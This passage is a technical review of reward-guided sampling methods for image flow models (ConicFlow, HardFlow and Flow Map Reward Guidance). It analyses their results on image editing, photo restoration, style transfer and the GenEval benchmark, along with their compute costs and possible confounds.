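Another test varied the length of ConicFlow's window on four editing prompts:

| Steps planned | Median reward gain | Median control energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 68.7 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 70.6 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 90.3 |
| 8 | 4.95 | 101.4 |

Planning two steps instead of one raised the gain by 12% and lowered the energy by 12%. Longer plans raised the gain further, but mostly at a much higher energy. Khalafi and colleagues consider two steps the best choice for the control objective.

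In theory, an eight-step plan should do at least as well on that objective, because it covers the whole trajectory. The solver probably did not get close to the best eight-step plan in its 24 iterations. In the main image experiments, it also left out how a push changes the model's velocity later in the window, and accounting for that change is part of the reason to plan ahead.

Even with a one-step window, ConicFlow gained far more reward than FMRG's 2.39 in a similar test with an additional seed. Most of its advantage on images therefore seems to come from how it solves each step rather than from looking several steps ahead. One possible reason is its optimizer, Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, while FMRG takes plain gradient steps.

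Where the reward was evaluated mattered more than the window's length. Scoring the end of the window instead of the predicted finished image lowered the median gain from 4.79 to 3.25 and raised the energy from 68.7 to 86.9, although it cut the time from 238 seconds to 90.

### Requiring a minimum score

In the constrained experiment, the sampler's only objective was to use as little control energy as possible while bringing the PickScore for one to three edit prompts up to a threshold. Khalafi and colleagues set each threshold at 1.1 to 1.5 times the unguided image's score and compared ConicFlow with HardFlow in 86 cases.

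ConicFlow met the constraints in nearly 100% of cases at every threshold, whereas HardFlow's success rate fell as the thresholds rose. HardFlow also used up to 20 times as much control energy, and its images developed noise and artifacts at the higher thresholds. HardFlow did meet every constraint in its own paper's face-editing test, which used a different model and a limit on visual change.

Part of the gap may come from the changes that Khalafi and colleagues made to HardFlow. The original code doubles the penalty when a violation persists, but on this task doubling produced control energies orders of magnitude above ConicFlow's, so they kept the penalty fixed. A fixed penalty makes a difficult constraint harder to meet within the solver's 40 gradient steps. They also reduced the solver's step size because pilot runs diverged.

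The highest thresholds are also questionable as goals for editing. The unguided images scored between 19.2 and 22.5, so a factor of 1.5 requires scores of about 29 to 34. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised its average only to 23.2. A score of 30 probably comes from exploiting weaknesses in the scoring network, so a hard constraint at that level would force the sampler to hack the reward. A constraint that limits visual change, like the one in HardFlow's face-editing test, instead restricts how much the sampler can alter the image to raise its score.

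## How well does flow-map guidance perform, and at what cost?

Huang and colleagues tested Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG) with four kinds of reward: agreement with a damaged photograph, similarity to a reference style, human-preference scores and the judgment of a vision-language model. All the tests used flow maps distilled from one image model, FLUX.1-dev. The clearest result is in text-to-image generation, where FMRG matched the score of a method that took about 60 times as long. The tests are weaker evidence of why FMRG works, because the methods they compare differ in several ways at once.

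### Restoring photographs

The restoration tests used 1,000 dog photographs from the AFHQ-Dog dataset and 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, all 256 pixels square. The program damaged each photograph in one of three ways: it shrank it to 64 pixels square, applied a strong motion blur, or masked a 64-pixel square in the center. It then added a little random noise. The competing methods were DPS, FlowChef and FlowDPS, which predict the finished image with a single Euler step.

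Each cell gives PSNR in decibels (higher is better), followed by FID (lower is better).

| Task | DPS | FlowChef | FlowDPS | FMRG-E | FMRG-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, enlarging | 18.1 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 43.3 | 27.0 / 34.6 | 27.1 / 25.5 | 27.4 / 29.5 |
| Dogs, deblurring | 16.7 / 58.6 | 26.8 / 38.6 | 26.1 / 36.8 | 27.3 / 23.1 | 27.4 / 24.4 |
| Dogs, filling in | 17.2 / 95.3 | 24.1 / 35.1 | 26.1 / 44.1 | 26.1 / 24.7 | 26.7 / 31.2 |
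| Faces, enlarging | 18.7 / 119.3 | 26.7 / 117.0 | 27.7 / 61.9 | 27.5 / 62.6 | 28.2 / 56.0 |
| Faces, deblurring | 20.2 / 127.9 | 24.5 / 109.3 | 26.9 / 64.6 | 28.1 / 38.5 | 28.6 / 41.3 |
| Faces, filling in | 18.9 / 137.4 | 25.4 / 76.5 | 27.9 / 73.3 | 28.7 / 35.2 | 29.5 / 44.0 |
| Network calls | 100–200 | 100–200 | 100–200 | 100 | 400 |

The paper also reports LPIPS, SSIM (which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast) and KID (a relative of FID), making 30 comparisons in all. FMRG-J, the version with the endpoint Jacobian, beat every baseline in 29 of them and tied in the other, but it used two to four times as many network calls as the baselines. FMRG-E, the version without the Jacobian, used no more calls than the baselines and lost to FlowDPS in five comparisons: SSIM for enlarging dog images, and every measure except LPIPS for enlarging face images.

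Comparing FMRG-E with FlowDPS is the closest test of the flow map itself. On the dog photographs, the two have nearly equal PSNR for enlarging and filling in images, but FMRG-E has a much lower FID. The flow map therefore seems to help mainly by producing more realistic detail, and less by bringing each pixel closer to the original. The comparison is imperfect because FMRG-E stopped guiding at $t = 0.67$ and made five gradient updates per step, while the tuned FlowDPS made one.

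DPS scored 8 to 11 decibels lower than FMRG-J. The cause is more likely DPS's gradient or step size than its Euler estimate of the finished image, since FlowChef uses the same estimate and scored 24 to 27 decibels. Unlike FMRG-J, this version of DPS did not rescale its gradient at every step.

Huang and colleagues also claim that FMRG-E works with as few as three calls and matches baselines that use two to ten times as many. For enlarging face images, FMRG-E without early stopping had an LPIPS of 0.248 with six calls, 0.217 with 12 and 0.197 with 30 (lower is better for both LPIPS and KID). With tuning and 100 calls, FlowChef scored 0.237 and FlowDPS 0.205. FMRG-E therefore achieved a better LPIPS than FlowChef with about an eighth of the calls, and than FlowDPS with about a third. Its KID remained worse than that of FlowDPS, at between 0.049 and 0.059 for these numbers of calls, compared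 with 0.040.

In the main tests, every method also received a short text prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". Without the prompt, FlowDPS and FlowChef performed much worse, while FMRG's performance changed little. This matters because a user may not have a suitable description of a damaged photograph.

### Transferring a style

For style transfer, the reward compared statistics from an early layer of a CLIP network for the generated image and a reference picture. Huang and colleagues chose 16 reference pictures and had GPT-4o write three prompts of increasing difficulty for each. They allowed every method up to 100 calls and reported its best configuration. The two final scores, also computed with CLIP, measure the image's similarity to the reference picture and to the prompt.

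| Method | Similarity to the style picture | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.625 | 0.262 |
| FlowChef | 0.632 | 0.282 |
| FlowDPS | 0.631 | 0.294 |
| FMRG-E | 0.646 | 0.290 |
| FMRG-J | 0.649 | 0.299 |

FMRG-J scored best in both columns, but FlowDPS followed the prompt slightly better than FMRG-E. The differences are small for a test with only 48 prompts, and without a row for unguided images, the table does not show how much style any method added. The style score is also not independent of the reward, because both come from CLIP. The example pictures support the ranking more clearly, since DPS largely missed the style and FlowChef produced artifacts.

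### Text-to-image generation

The 553-prompt GenEval benchmark is a more independent test because the reward does not use its object detector. The overall score is the plain average of accuracy in six categories: single object, two objects, counting, colors, relative position, and assigning different colors to different objects. The guidance used the four-part preference reward, with weights of 5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward, 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP.

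Huang and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt, at 512 pixels square, and measured time and memory on an H100 data-center processor.

| Method | GenEval | Counting | Position | Network calls | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unguided | 0.662 | 0.697 | 0.212 | 50 | – | – |
| Flow map, unguided | 0.668 | 0.637 | 0.210 | 8 | – | – |
| ReNO | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.172 | 58 | 21.9 | 48.2 |
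| Flow map, best of 32 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.260 | 128 | 13.1 | 35.9 |
| Flow-map trajectory tilting | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.310 | 1,400 | 337.5 | 73.5 |
| FMRG-E | 0.766 | 0.828 | 0.297 | 100 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| FMRG-J | 0.770 | 0.863 | 0.295 | 20 | 5.5 | 48.2 |
| FMRG-J | 0.800 | 0.884 | 0.292 | 100 | 24.8 | 48.2 |

Each score has an estimated standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the scores of FMRG-J with 20 calls, FMRG-E and trajectory tilting are indistinguishable. FMRG-J with 100 calls leads trajectory tilting by 2.9 points, which is about three times the standard error of the difference and unlikely to be chance.

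The gains vary by category. Compared with the unguided flow map, FMRG-J with 100 calls raised counting accuracy by 25 points and color assignment accuracy by 21 points (from 56.0% to 77.2%). Accuracy on relative position rose by only 8 points and stayed below 30%. The other methods that use this reward did little better on position, which suggests that the preference networks are poor at detecting whether one object is to the left of another, a weakness that better optimization cannot fix.

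ReNO, which optimizes only the starting noise, took 50 gradient steps. Its score peaked at about that point and fell with further optimization.

### Does the number of calls measure the cost?

Huang and colleagues advertise a saving of up to 70 times on their project page. That figure compares the 20 calls of FMRG-J with the 1,400 of trajectory tilting. The measured speedup is close to this, at 61 times.

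The ratio depends partly on how Huang and colleagues configured trajectory tilting. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) introduced that method in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, using a different flow map of the same FLUX model and the same four reward networks. For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues reran it on their own flow map with seven particles, two copies of each, 20 steps and a look-ahead of depth four. These settings require 1,400 calls if every step takes one call to move and four to look ahead. A flow map can look ahead in a single call, which would reduce the total to 560 and the saving to a factor of 28, though perhaps at some loss of quality.

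Counting calls makes FMRG look faster than it is relative to simpler methods. FMRG-J took 0.25 to 0.28 seconds per call, compared with 0.10 for best-of-32 selection, because it also passes gradients back through the reward networks, the image decoder and the flow map. With 20 calls, FMRG-J was still 2.4 times as fast as best-of-32, at a similar score. With 100 calls, it took 1.9 times as long as best-of-32, even though it used fewer calls.

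In that time, best-of-N selection could have scored about 60 images instead of 32. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 60 lies about a quarter of a standard deviation above the best of 32. Judging by the results from the first 32 images, this would add roughly one point to the GenEval score, so FMRG-J would probably still lead by about three points at equal time.

FMRG-E is harder to justify on this task. It took longer than best-of-32 and scored only 0.8 points higher. It was also slower than FMRG-J at the same number of calls, even though it skips the backward pass through the flow map. This is probably because it made three gradient updates per step instead of one.

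FMRG-E's advantage is that it uses less memory. At this resolution, FMRG-J needs about 48 gigabytes, just over what is available on a 48-gigabyte L40S card, while FMRG-E fits on one. The difference is smaller at 256 pixels, where FMRG-J needs 27.5 gigabytes and FMRG-E needs 23.3.

For restoring photographs, the number of calls predicts running time better. On an L40S, FMRG-E, FMRG-J, FlowChef and FlowDPS each took between 28 and 36 seconds for 200 calls. At those rates, FMRG-J would take about 71 seconds per photograph for the 400 calls used in its best results, while FlowDPS would take about 32 seconds with 200 calls. FMRG-E would take about 15 seconds and is the better choice for most restoration work.

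### When does the Jacobian help?

Huang and colleagues recommend FMRG-E for measurement rewards and FMRG-J for rewards based on large neural networks. They reason that a measurement reward peaks near realistic images but a preference score may peak far from them, which makes the Jacobian's suppression of unrealistic directions more important for preference scores.

On GenEval, FMRG-J scored 3.4 points higher than FMRG-E at 100 calls and matched FMRG-E's score with only 20. In one example pair, FMRG-E's image earned a higher reward but had visible artifacts, which also fits the explanation.

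On the six restoration tasks, FMRG-E had a lower FID than FMRG-J on five, with a quarter of the calls. This fits less well with the idea that the Jacobian keeps samples realistic, which would imply a lower FID for FMRG-J. FMRG-J matched the original pixels better, with a higher PSNR on all six tasks.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the Jacobian, because the two versions also differ in the strength and timing of their guidance. On GenEval, both stopped guiding at $t = 0.25$. FMRG-E's weight, $t(1-t_+)$, rises from zero to only about 0.19 by then, so its guidance is weakest while the image's layout can still change. FMRG-J guides at full relative strength from the first step. Some of its lead may come from this difference in timing, and running both versions with the same schedule would show whether it does.

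For the vision-language reward, the team used only FMRG-J and reported pictures without scores. The unguided model failed on prompts such as a three-by-three grid of tiles with the center one missing, even with several starting noises, while the guided pictures were correct. These examples show that guidance can work with a seven-billion-parameter reward network, but not how often it does.

### What else could explain the gains?

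Every FMRG score on GenEval includes the halfway selection among three samples described earlier. Huang and colleagues say that this selection consistently improves results, but they give no GenEval score without it. Its effect can be roughly estimated from the best-of-32 result, which was 9 points above the unguided flow map. The best of three samples from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.07 for the best of 32. If the gain on GenEval scales in proportion, choosing among three would add between three and four points, about a third of the 10-point gain that FMRG-J achieved with 20 calls.

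Selection could matter more when the reward's slope points in a poor direction. In the neon-sign test described earlier, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that choosing among several images repaired most of the damage done by a different guidance method. They found the same for a station display that had to read "NEXT TRAIN MARS".

It is also unclear whether the reported 20 and 100 calls include the two samples the program discards. If they cover only the selected sample, the true totals are double, and the saving over trajectory tilting falls from 70-fold to 35-fold.

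FMRG-J's lead on GenEval may be partly due to how its settings were chosen. The team tuned the restoration settings on separate images, but they scored their search over stopping times and other settings on GenEval itself, and the headline score of 0.800 equals the best result in that search. Picking the highest of ten equally good settings would add about one point by luck alone. Trajectory tilting ran with a single published configuration, so it did not have this advantage. A one-point bias would narrow FMRG-J's lead but not remove it.

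FMRG is "training-free" in that it requires no training for a new reward, but someone must first distill a flow map from the image model. The map for the GenEval tests took 43,000 training steps, and the restoration tests used a second map trained at the lower resolution. DPS, FlowChef and FlowDPS work with the original model. Distillation is worthwhile for a model that many people will guide with many rewards, and the maps for FLUX.1-dev are public. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, good large flow maps are still scarce for other models, and the quality of guidance depends on the quality of the map. How strongly it depends on the map is unknown, because only one image model has been tested.

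The experiments do not test the control theory directly. Huang and colleagues report rewards, benchmark scores and image quality, but not the control energy or the value of the objective the method is meant to minimize. Their baselines also omit OC-Flow, which addresses the same control problem through iterative correction. A higher GenEval score could come from solving that problem more accurately, but it could equally come from a sharper prediction of the finished image, well-chosen step sizes or selection. A direct test would compute the objective for greedy and iterative solutions at the same $\lambda$ and check whether solutions with lower objective values also produce better images.

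### Tests by other groups

No independent replication of the GenEval or restoration results appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest is the ConicFlow comparison in the previous section, which Khalafi and colleagues ran at three other universities. It shows that groups other than FMRG's developers can raise rewards with the method, but it does not test the benchmark scores or the claimed savings.

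There is also no comparison with the gradient-free method of *Trust-Region Noise Search*. Plain best-of-32 selection already comes within about a point of FMRG-J at 20 calls, so a better search method with the same flow map and running time might match or beat it.
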